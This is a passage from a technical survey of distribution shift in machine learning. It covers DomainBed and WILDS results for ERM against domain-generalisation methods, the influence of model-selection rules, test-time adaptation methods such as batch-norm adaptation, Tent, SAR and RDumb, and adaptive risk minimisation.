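| RSC (suppresses the most active features) | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| Class-conditional adversarial training | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. CORAL is an exception in their own table, leading by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, but they report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. They recommend either ERM or CORAL.

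The one-point figure also depends on the choice of datasets. With training-domain validation, nearly every method scores about 52% on Colored MNIST and 98% on rotated digits, and these ties shrink the differences between the averages. On the other five datasets, CORAL averages 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, still a small lead for a method that adds a penalty and needs domain labels.

ERM also did well against published results. On the four datasets with enough earlier work to compare, it averaged 81.9%, while the best published competitor on each averaged 81.6%. This is partly because DomainBed uses ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in some earlier papers. On the five datasets without handwritten digits, the larger network raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%, a gain about four times CORAL's lead over ERM on those datasets. On PACS, a method called RSC had a better published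 score than ERM (87.8% against 85.5%), but it reached only 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it.

They cautioned that better implementations might still beat ERM, and that many of the methods can behave like ERM because the hyperparameter search can set their penalty weight close to zero. They also doubted that the datasets were a sensible test, because someone who wants to classify cartoons would do better to label a few cartoons than to train on photographs.

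### How choosing on the test domain flatters a method

Colored MNIST shows the effect most clearly. In the hardest case, colour is a good guide to the label in both training domains but wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, where accuracy was:

| | Training-domain validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% |

The hyperparameter search covered IRM penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000. IRM behaves like ERM when the weight is small, but a large weight can make it rely less on colour. Models that use colour score higher than those that don't on validation data from the training domains, but lower on validation data from the test domain.

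A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would therefore report a lead of more than 48 points for IRM. The lead is 0.2 points when both are tuned on the training domains and about 30 when both are tuned on the test domain. The 30-point lead reflects a real difference between the methods, because some settings of IRM do use colour less. But nobody could identify those settings without labels from the test domain, and 58.5% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

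Suppose a new penalty has no effect on average, but accuracy on the test domain varies between its settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 settings will then be about 3.7 points above the average, so the penalty will appear to improve accuracy if the baseline is run only once, with default settings.

Leave-one-domain-out validation is closer to the real task than training-domain validation because it scores models on domains they have not seen, but it gave worse results for every method. ERM's average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, about 2.1 of which came from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only two training domains, so leaving one out means training on a single domain. If colour predicts opposite labels in the two domains, a model that learns colour from one scores very badly on the other, and a model that has learned nothing scores better. ERM's accuracy was 50% in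 the two cases where this happens, so leave-one-domain-out validation probably selected models that were guessing. It may work better with dozens of domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. Better rules could improve accuracy, since choosing ERM's settings on the test domain raised its accuracy on TerraIncognita from 46.1% to 53.0%.

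### Shifts from real use

*WILDS* presents ten datasets, assembled with experts in each field, to replace cartoons and coloured digits with shifts that people who use machine learning face. In one, a model looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In another, it identifies 182 animal species in photographs from new camera traps, which passing animals trigger. Others cover satellite images from later years, product reviews by new users, and online comments that mention particular demographic groups.

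The table gives ERM's score on familiar data, then the scores of ERM and three other methods on the shifted data.

| Task | Measure | ERM, familiar | ERM, shifted | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
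| Reviews, new users | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

The meaning of "familiar" varies by row. For tumours and animals, it means new images from hospitals or cameras in the training data. Such a comparison can mislead if the new hospital's slides are inherently harder, as LabelMe's photographs were in Torralba and Efros's experiment. For land use, the team kept the test images nearly the same and mixed data from the later years into the training set, so the 16-point gap is not due to harder images. In the last two rows, the familiar score is an average over the whole test set. The 18-point gap for reviews therefore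 shows how much accuracy varies between users, and part of it might remain even for users in the training data.

CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points on the animal dataset and also beat it on the comment dataset. IRM and group DRO beat ERM only on the comment dataset. Some methods did much worse than ERM, as IRM did on the animal dataset. The tumour results are noisy, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between runs, and they come from a single test hospital.

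The comments are the exception because they involve subpopulation shift, so a method can give more weight to the small groups in the training data. Balancing the classes alone did about as well as group DRO. The WILDS team attribute most of CORAL's and IRM's gains to the extra sampling of minority groups in their implementation.

WILDS also differs from DomainBed in how it handles model selection. It provides a validation set that comes from outside the training distribution and is separate from the test set. For satellite images, for example, training uses the years before 2013, validation uses 2013 to 2015, and testing uses 2016 onwards. This approach is realistic when labels are available from a few spare domains, but it did not help the specialised methods overtake ERM.

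WILDS includes only shifts that clearly hurt ordinary models. The team tried others, including changes of place and time in a driving dataset, but left them out because accuracy hardly fell. So WILDS shows how bad real shifts can be, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are that bad.

A 2022 extension of WILDS added unlabelled data, which methods can use to adapt to a domain before being scored on it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the study found that using it often failed to improve on a strong ERM baseline.

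### Too few training domains?

One explanation for these results is that the benchmarks have too few domains. DomainBed's datasets each have three to six, one of which is always held out of training. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), proved that no method can do well in general with so few domains, however many examples each one contains.

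In their construction there are $m$ possible inputs, and domains can disagree about the label of each. The aim is to find the classifier with the lowest average error over all domains. With $E$ training domains and unlimited data from each, the expected excess error of any method, in the worst case, is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $h$ measures how strongly domains lean towards one label. If 55% of domains give an input the label 1 and 45% give it 0, then $h=0.1$.

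The reason is that each domain is like one toss of a biased coin. A million examples from one domain reveal that domain's labels perfectly, but finding the label that most domains share requires seeing many domains. If the domains are almost evenly split, the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for an error of $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes four times as many domains. If a clear majority share a label, the number grows as $1/\epsilon$.

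Wang, Wu and Zhang also tested the effect of adding domains to Colored MNIST. They drew the strength of the link between colour and label at random for each training domain, and used a test domain where colour carried no information. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training domains | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.3 |
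| 48 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.4 |

The highest possible accuracy here is about 75%. More domains helped every method, but they helped ERM as much as most of the others, and with 192 domains the best method led ERM by 0.2 points. ERM benefits because colour agreed with the label in some domains and disagreed in others. Over many domains these correlations cancel out in the pooled data, so colour doesn't help ERM predict the label.

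The lower bound therefore explains why accuracy on new domains is poor, but not why the specialised methods fail to beat ERM, because it applies to all methods. WILDS is also evidence against using the bound to explain that failure. Its training data include more than 200 camera traps in one task and more than 40,000 groups of similar molecules in another, where the goal is to predict molecular properties. On the molecular task, CORAL scored 17.9 and IRM 15.6, compared with 27.2 for ERM.

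Wang, Wu and Zhang also overstate DomainBed's results. They write that no method did better than guessing on the reversed colours under any selection rule, but IRM scored 58.5% with test-domain validation, which is better than guessing.

Existing theory does not explain ERM's success either. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested the bound of Ben-David and colleagues on many ERM models and found that it did not tightly account for their accuracy on unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz offer the simpler hypothesis that accuracy on a new domain depends mostly on how good the pretrained network was. This fits the large gain from ResNet-50, but two sizes of one network are not enough evidence for a general rule.

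### One labelling rule for every domain

Zhu and colleagues argue that ERM is hard to beat because most benchmarks involve covariate shift. A dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so one classifier can be right in both, and pooling the data is a reasonable way to find it. If the same input has different labels in different domains, they argue, a predictor needs some information about the domain.

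They compare pooled ERM, which learns a function $f(x)$, with domain-informed ERM, which learns $f(x,m)$. Here $m$ is some information about the domain, such as an annotator's age or a sample of the domain's unlabelled inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' marginal transfer is the special case of domain-informed ERM where $m$ is the distribution of inputs.

Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{info}}$ be the lowest possible error rates of the two kinds, and $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{info}}$ the classifiers that reach them. Let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the probability of the most likely label, given $x$ and $m$, minus that of the second most likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that

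$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{info}}\}\big]\;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{info}}\;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{info}})$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. Knowing about the domain therefore helps if it often changes the best answer, and if the changed answer is a confident one.

Suppose 80% of older annotators and 30% of younger ones find a sentence offensive, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, 55% find it offensive, so the pooled classifier predicts "offensive" and is right 55% of the time. A classifier that is given the annotator's age predicts "offensive" for the older group and "not offensive" for the younger, and is right 75% of the time. The two classifiers' predictions differ for the younger half of the annotators, for whom $\gamma=0.7-0.3=0.4$. The lower bound is $0.5\times0.4=0.2$,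 which equals the gain in accuracy.

Under covariate shift, the best classifier does not use $m$, so the gain is zero. Domain information can still help a model too simple to represent that classifier. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 2 in one domain, with the border between classes at 1, and from 4 to 6 in the other, with the border at 5. A classifier with a single threshold gets half of one domain wrong, but it can be perfect in both if $m$ can shift the threshold. A more flexible model would not need $m$, so this advantage disappears as models grow.

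Their experiments support the theory unevenly. The most striking one uses sentences that people rated from very negative to very positive, with about 40% disagreement. A language model trained on pooled data predicted 49.1% of the ratings correctly, and IRM, group DRO and CORAL did no better. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the input raised this to 90.5%.

That gain is suspiciously large. The profile has twelve entries, including age, income, region and politics, which may be enough to identify individual people. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the test annotators also appear in the training set. If the same annotators appear in both, the model could have learned their individual habits, which would not help with a new annotator.

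The experiment on the product reviews from WILDS is cleaner, because all 1,334 reviewers in the test set were new. Here $m$ was a sample of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. In the third experiment, on PACS, a short description of the style raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and by less with larger networks, as the theory predicts.

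The argument also fits some of DomainBed's results. Adaptive risk minimisation, which uses a batch of inputs from the domain, scored about the same as ERM on most datasets but had the highest score with training-domain validation on Colored MNIST, where the labelling rule varies between domains. Marginal transfer showed no such gain, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz estimated the domain's distribution from a single test image, so they tested the method without the information it was designed to use.

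However, covariate shift cannot be the only explanation, because IRM, CORAL and group DRO also failed to beat ERM on the new reviewers, where people do rate differently. Zhu and colleagues would reply that these methods predict from $x$ alone, so they can't adjust to the reviewer. It remains unclear how often unlabelled inputs reveal enough about the domain to help, and a gain of one point on reviews suggests that they sometimes reveal little.

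### Where ERM loses

These results come from particular benchmarks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned that a claim such as "no method beats ERM" holds only for the setting where it was tested. Two comparisons from May 2026 covered other settings.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested ERM and eight specialised methods on inputs that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. The tasks were recognising actions, diagnosing faults in a motor from its vibrations and noise, and judging whether a speaker's opinion is positive. The researchers trained 7,402 networks, following DomainBed's approach of giving every method an equal hyperparameter search and using training-domain validation.

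They conclude that the specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. This is right for judging opinions, where the best method, MOOSA, scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%. But the gains were more than marginal on motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, and on recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, where the best method reached 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. DomainBed also had leads of this size on single datasets. For example, Mixup led ERM by 7.3 points on TerraIncognita with leave-one-domain-out validation, but its lead was under 2 points with the other two selection rules.

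Dong and colleagues also stress that no method is best everywhere. MBCD, which did best in the kitchens, did worse than ERM on motor faults. But a method can be worth using without being the best. MOOSA was more accurate than ERM, by 3.5 points on average, in all ten of the averages they report for training on several domains (four combinations of video, sound and motion on each of two action datasets, plus the other two tasks). CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in all ten, by smaller margins.

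MOOSA adds extra training tasks, such as predicting the features of one kind of data from another. These may help here because they use relationships between kinds of data, which single images lack. The gains still leave most of the problem unsolved, since a model trained directly on data from the new operating condition diagnosed 99.9% of motor faults. All the methods also got much worse when the researchers corrupted an input or removed one kind of data.

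The second comparison concerns what Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call provenance shift, where the sources of data stay the same but the share of each label within a source changes. For example, one clinic may have contributed notes chosen because they mention drug abuse. A model trained on them can learn to treat that clinic's writing style as a sign of drug abuse, and it will then raise false alarms once the clinic sends its ordinary notes.

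Tan and colleagues built training sets in which 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label, then swapped these shares in the test set. They used clinical notes and hate speech, and measured worst-group accuracy. Averaged over three datasets, ERM and group DRO both scored 57%, CORAL scored 58% and IRM scored 59%. Discarding training examples until the label no longer depended on the source worked best, scoring 65%.

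With 100 texts from each source, this means keeping 20 positive and 20 negative ones from each and discarding the other 120. Repeating the rarer examples instead, which discards nothing, scored 64%. Both methods are ordinary training on rebalanced data. As with Waterbirds and the online comments in WILDS, changing the mix of training data can help more than a new objective if the sources are known and will reappear in use, but it offers no such remedy for a hospital absent from the training data.

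Better model selection would not have prevented ERM's loss of accuracy here. Tan and colleagues tracked its worst-group accuracy on the swapped data throughout training, and it never came close to its accuracy on the original mix. Across five training runs, a good score on familiar data did not predict a good score after the swap. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, since worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the link between source and label moved away from the one in training. They suggest measuring this relationship before deployment by testing the model on deliberately altered mixtures of existing data.

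## From 2020: Adapting an already trained model at test time

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with product reviews suggested that a model can make some use of a new domain's unlabelled inputs if its training prepared it to. Test-time adaptation is meant to provide a similar benefit after training, without any data from the new domain in advance.

Researchers have mostly tested test-time adaptation on artificially damaged photographs. ImageNet-C takes 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same to small images in 10 and 100 classes. Each corruption at each level acts as a new domain. The corruption changes the image but not its correct label, so this is covariate shift, the easiest case for a method that adapts without labels.

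### Replacing the stored statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values in each channel within a standard range. A layer subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ learned in training:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, batch normalisation computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the current batch. At test time, the network normally uses fixed values stored from the training data. Batch-normalisation adaptation instead computes them from the test batch.

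Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog changes these to 6 and 1. A pattern that gave 12 on a clear day, one standard deviation above the mean, now gives 7. The layer normalises this to $(7-10)/2=-1.5$ with the stored training values, so a strong response looks like a weak one. With the foggy batch's values, it gets $(7-6)/1=1$, the same as on a clear day.

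A small batch gives unreliable estimates. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mixed the stored statistics (marked $s$) with those of a test batch of $n$ images (marked $t$):

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}$$

The constant $N$ sets how many test images the stored statistics count as. With $N=16$ and 48 foggy images, $w$ is 0.75. The mean in the example then becomes 7 and the pattern's value becomes 0, more than halfway from $-1.5$ to 1.

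This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% with all 50,000 images that share a corruption. Schneider and colleagues found that it improved all 25 networks they took from a public library. They concluded that corrupted images still contain the features the networks rely on, but that these features are shifted and rescaled.

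The method works only if the images in a batch share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled images with all the different corruptions together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On a set of unaltered photographs that are exceptionally hard for ImageNet networks to classify, the error rate stayed above 99%. A later method, ARM-BN, trains a model specifically for this kind of adjustment.

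### Practising another task on the test image

Test-time training changes the network's weights. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a network a second task that supplies its own labels, predicting whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the early layers $\theta_e$ and have separate later layers, $\theta_m$ for recognising objects and $\theta_s$ for predicting rotation. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, $\ell_m+\ell_s$.

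When a test image $x$ arrives, the method makes altered copies of it, rotates them, and adjusts the shared layers to predict the rotations better:

$$\theta_e^*\approx\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ \ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

The network then classifies $x$ with $\theta_e^*$ and $\theta_m$. The standard version takes ten small steps per image and discards the changes afterwards. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, so it can learn from successive images.

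At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, the online version of test-time training has an average error rate of 20.4% over the 15 corruptions, compared with 22.6% for a domain adaptation method that had the entire unlabelled test set during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the domain adaptation method has to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas test-time training can forget the clean ones. The advantage may not be general, because test-time training had the higher error rate in a later comparison with a different set-up, at 17.5% against 16.7%.

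Learning to predict rotation improves object recognition only if the two tasks require similar changes to the shared layers. For a simple class of models, Sun and colleagues proved that the update helps if the gradients of the two losses are sufficiently aligned. MLDG encourages a similar alignment between domains. Their results on video frames are consistent with the proof. Accuracy on dogs was 21.6%, compared with 15.5% for the same network left fixed, but accuracy on aeroplanes did not change, perhaps because an aeroplane in the sky can point in any direction.

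### Making the model more confident

Test-time training has to alter the original training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, wanted a method that works with any suitable trained network, without its training data. Tent minimises the entropy of the network's own predictions on a batch of $n$ test images:

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}p_\theta(c\mid x_i)\,\log p_\theta(c\mid x_i)$$

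Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one. With two classes, a 60:40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90:10 prediction 0.33, so training to minimise entropy pushes each prediction towards the class that already has the highest probability.

Training a network to lower the entropy of its own predictions can work because confident predictions are more often right, and because all the images share the parameters being changed. A change that suits the clear cases may therefore also improve predictions on the doubtful ones. Tent changes only the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, changing all the parameters never improved on the original network. Tent also recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch. After making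 its predictions for a batch, it takes one gradient step to lower their entropy, which affects its predictions for the next batch.

These are the percentage error rates from the original comparisons. The CIFAR columns are for the highest severity level, and the ImageNet-C column is an average over all five levels. The unadapted figure for ImageNet-C comes from *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (2021).

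| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 | 59.5 |
| Domain-adversarial training, with unlabelled test images | 18.3 | 38.9 | not tested |
| Test-time training | 17.5 | 45.0 | not tested |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 17.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 | 44.0 |

Tent was the best in every column, but most of its gain came from replacing the statistics, which requires no learning. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) confirms the importance of this step by showing that several adaptation methods lost their entire gain when they kept the stored statistics and changed only $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

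Tent also made performance worse on one shift. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent increased this to 79.8%. Tent trains a network to be more confident in its own predictions, which can reinforce errors when most of those predictions are wrong.

### When the batch misleads the model

The early tests used favourable batches: 64 or more images, in random order, all with the same corruption. Each of these conditions matters.

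With few images, the batch mean is a noisy estimate. Suppose a new domain shifts a channel's mean by $\delta$, and the channel's standard deviation is $\sigma$. Keeping the stored mean leaves a squared error of $\delta^2$. Using the mean of $n$ independent inputs leaves an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, so it is better only if

$$|\delta|>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that, in a model of this choice between keeping and recentring, the critical shift falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The shift must exceed half a standard deviation with four inputs, but only a tenth with 100.

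If one class dominates the batch, normalisation can remove the evidence for that class. For example, if a channel outputs 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else, a batch of only dogs has a mean of 8. Subtracting that mean gives every dog 0, the same value as an average image. A batch that mixes domains causes a different error. If half the images are clear and have a channel mean of 10, and half are foggy and have a mean of 6, the batch mean of 8 is wrong for both.

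A larger batch does not always show whether to adapt. The dog channel's mean could rise because of a new camera, in which case recentring helps, or because the batch contains a larger share of dogs, in which case recentring hurts. The 2026 paper proves that no rule can choose reliably between two situations that produce the same evidence but require different actions. Marginal transfer has a similar limit when two domains have the same inputs but different labels.

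Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, measured how much these conditions matter. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with one image at a time, with images sorted by class, and with all 15 corruptions mixed. They compared batch normalisation with group and layer normalisation, which calculate statistics within each image and so do not depend on the rest of the batch. Accuracy, in percent, was:

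| | ResNet-50, batch norm | ResNet-50, group norm | Vision transformer, layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent, one image at a time | 0.1 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| Tent, sorted by class | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 |
| Tent, mixed corruptions | 2.3 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| SAR, one image at a time | not tested | 34.5 | 56.3 |
| SAR, sorted by class | not tested | 37.2 | 58.0 |
| SAR, mixed corruptions | not tested | 38.3 | 57.1 |

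With batch normalisation, Tent ruined the network's accuracy in all three tests. An accuracy of 0.1% is what guessing would give with 1,000 classes. The other kinds of normalisation helped but did not prevent every failure, because the entropy loss reaches its minimum of zero when a network assigns every image to the same class with full confidence. Niu and colleagues saw the gradients suddenly become large and the network begin to assign every image to one class. The gradients then shrank almost to zero, which left the network stuck.

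Their repair, SAR, has three parts:

1. It skips images whose entropy is above a threshold, here $0.4\ln 1000\approx2.8$, because many of them produce large and unreliable gradients.
2. It minimises the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters, $\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}E(x;\theta+\epsilon)$. This favours flat regions, where one bad update does less harm.
3. It restores the original parameters if the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low, a sign of collapse.

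On the vision transformer with sorted images, plain entropy minimisation scored 47.6%. Skipping images raised this to 53.1%, the search for flat regions to 54.5%, and the restoring step to 58.2%. Nearly all of the last gain came from two corruptions, snow and frost, where the model had collapsed. SAR's averages still hide some failures. For example, with sorted images and group normalisation, it cut accuracy on elastically distorted images from 18.7% to 7.1%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties that keep the network's internal features from collapsing as well.

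Another approach changes the image instead of the network. *Back to the Source* (2022) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, to make a corrupted image look more like the training data. The method processes each image separately, so the composition of the batch has no effect. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, however, it took almost three seconds per image, over a thousand times as long as SAR, and reduced accuracy on foggy images.

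### Errors that build up over a long stream

When a method keeps its changes to the network after each input, the effects of its mistakes also persist. Suppose a network classifies a bus in fog as a truck with 60% confidence. Lowering the entropy makes "truck" more likely, so the network may classify the next bus in fog as a truck with 65% confidence, and each such error strengthens the next.

Short tests can miss this. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual ones. Each image has two corruptions, one of which slowly fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They balanced the two so that the unadapted network's accuracy stayed nearly constant, and made streams at three levels of difficulty. These are average accuracies for ResNet-50, in percent:

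| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA (restores 0.1% of the weights at each step) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive predictions) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
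| RDumb (ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, CoTTA and ETA all ended up worse than no adaptation on at least two levels, although CoTTA was designed for long streams. ETA had looked stable on the shorter benchmark, where it scored 43.8% compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. Batch-normalisation adaptation did not collapse, because it starts afresh with each batch. EATA did not collapse with ResNet-50 either, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted network and 50.2% for RDumb.

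RDumb restores the original weights at fixed intervals. Resetting does little harm because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps and then declines more slowly than it rose. Press and colleagues chose the interval using four corruptions that they left out of the tests. Resetting every 125 steps gave 42.1% accuracy, every 1,000 steps 46.7%, and every 2,000 steps 46.4%, so a wide range of intervals works. They also found that the weights keep growing as entropy minimisation continues, but grow dramatically only after accuracy has collapsed, which is too late to serve as a warning.

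*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. A driving system, for example, could return to the unadapted model at a bad moment. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) guides its resets by how concentrated predictions are on a few classes. Ambekar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GeneralizeFormer*, avoid the build-up altogether by training a second network to produce new values of $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the classifier's weights for each batch, always starting from the original model. They keep the stored statistics to make small batches less harmful.

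### Choosing settings without labels

Model selection is even harder in test-time adaptation than in domain generalisation, because the model keeps changing after it has been checked. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) cites *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) for the finding that results depend heavily on hyperparameters. It also reports that slow methods lose more accuracy when new images keep arriving before the earlier ones have been processed.

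Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways to choose the settings without test labels. Most worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only ones that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test images or data from the original training. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) found that when adaptation had damaged a model, label-free scores could not be relied on even for choosing the unadapted version, which was available as a safe option.

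Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether adaptation is safe to leave running. In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025), a vision transformer went through 15 corruptions in succession, and a version of Tent raised its average accuracy from 38.8% to about 58.6%. But *BP-TTA* (2026) reports that Tent and CoTTA still collapse on all three convolutional networks in one of its comparisons on changing streams. Both results are consistent with Niu and colleagues' 2023 finding that the outcome depends on the network's normalisation and the order of the images as much as on the method.

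More cautious methods can be stable but gain less. One method tested in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) scored 43.5% to 43.6% on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, whether it received one image or 128 at a time. The unadapted model scored 41.8%.

In medicine, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that the usual label-free signals fluctuate under shift and make performance unstable between centres. It recommends deciding case by case whether to update the model. *EviATTA* (2026) argues that a model's own predictions are too unreliable to guide adaptation when the data have shifted, and proposes having experts label a small amount of the new data. A few labels could also show when the unadapted model performs better.

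## From 2020: Adaptive risk minimisation, which trains a model to adapt

Zhang and colleagues tested their example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a" on a classifier trained on other people's handwriting. With ordinary training (ERM), the classifier answered "2", but the correct answer was "a".

A model trained with adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) can use the writer's other characters to decide whether the ambiguous one is a "2" or an "a". When Zhang and colleagues gave the model only two of the writer's characters, it also predicted "2". When they gave it a batch of 50 unlabelled characters, it predicted "a".

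The model learns this ability by adapting repeatedly during training. According to the Stanford AI Lab account, if the expected shift is a new user, one can simulate it by drawing a training batch from a single past user. The model adapts to this batch without labels, and training then updates the model to improve the predictions it makes after adapting.

As with the shifted blood-cell readings, no fixed classifier can solve this kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues observe that worst-group training can only trade errors in one domain against errors in the other. Choosing different features does not help either, because identical inputs have identical features.

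### The objective and the algorithm

ARM splits the model into two parts. The prediction model $g$, with parameters $\theta$, maps an input to a label. The adaptation model $h$, with parameters $\phi$, takes $\theta$ and $K$ unlabelled inputs from one domain and returns adjusted parameters $\theta'$. Training minimises the loss of the adjusted model:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_k,y_k)\sim P_z}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

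where $z$ is a training domain chosen at random, with the same chance for each. The loss before adaptation does not appear, so $\theta$ can be a poor classifier on its own as long as it is a good starting point. The objective is a version of the risk that marginal transfer minimises, with a batch of inputs in place of the full distribution $P_X$. By Lemma 9, the ideal adaptive model is therefore as good as a separate classifier for each domain if a domain's inputs determine its labelling rule.

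The algorithm has the following steps:

1. Initialise $\theta$ and $\phi$.
2. Choose a training domain $z$ at random.
3. Draw $K$ labelled examples $(x_k,y_k)$ from it.
4. Compute $\theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$ from the inputs alone.
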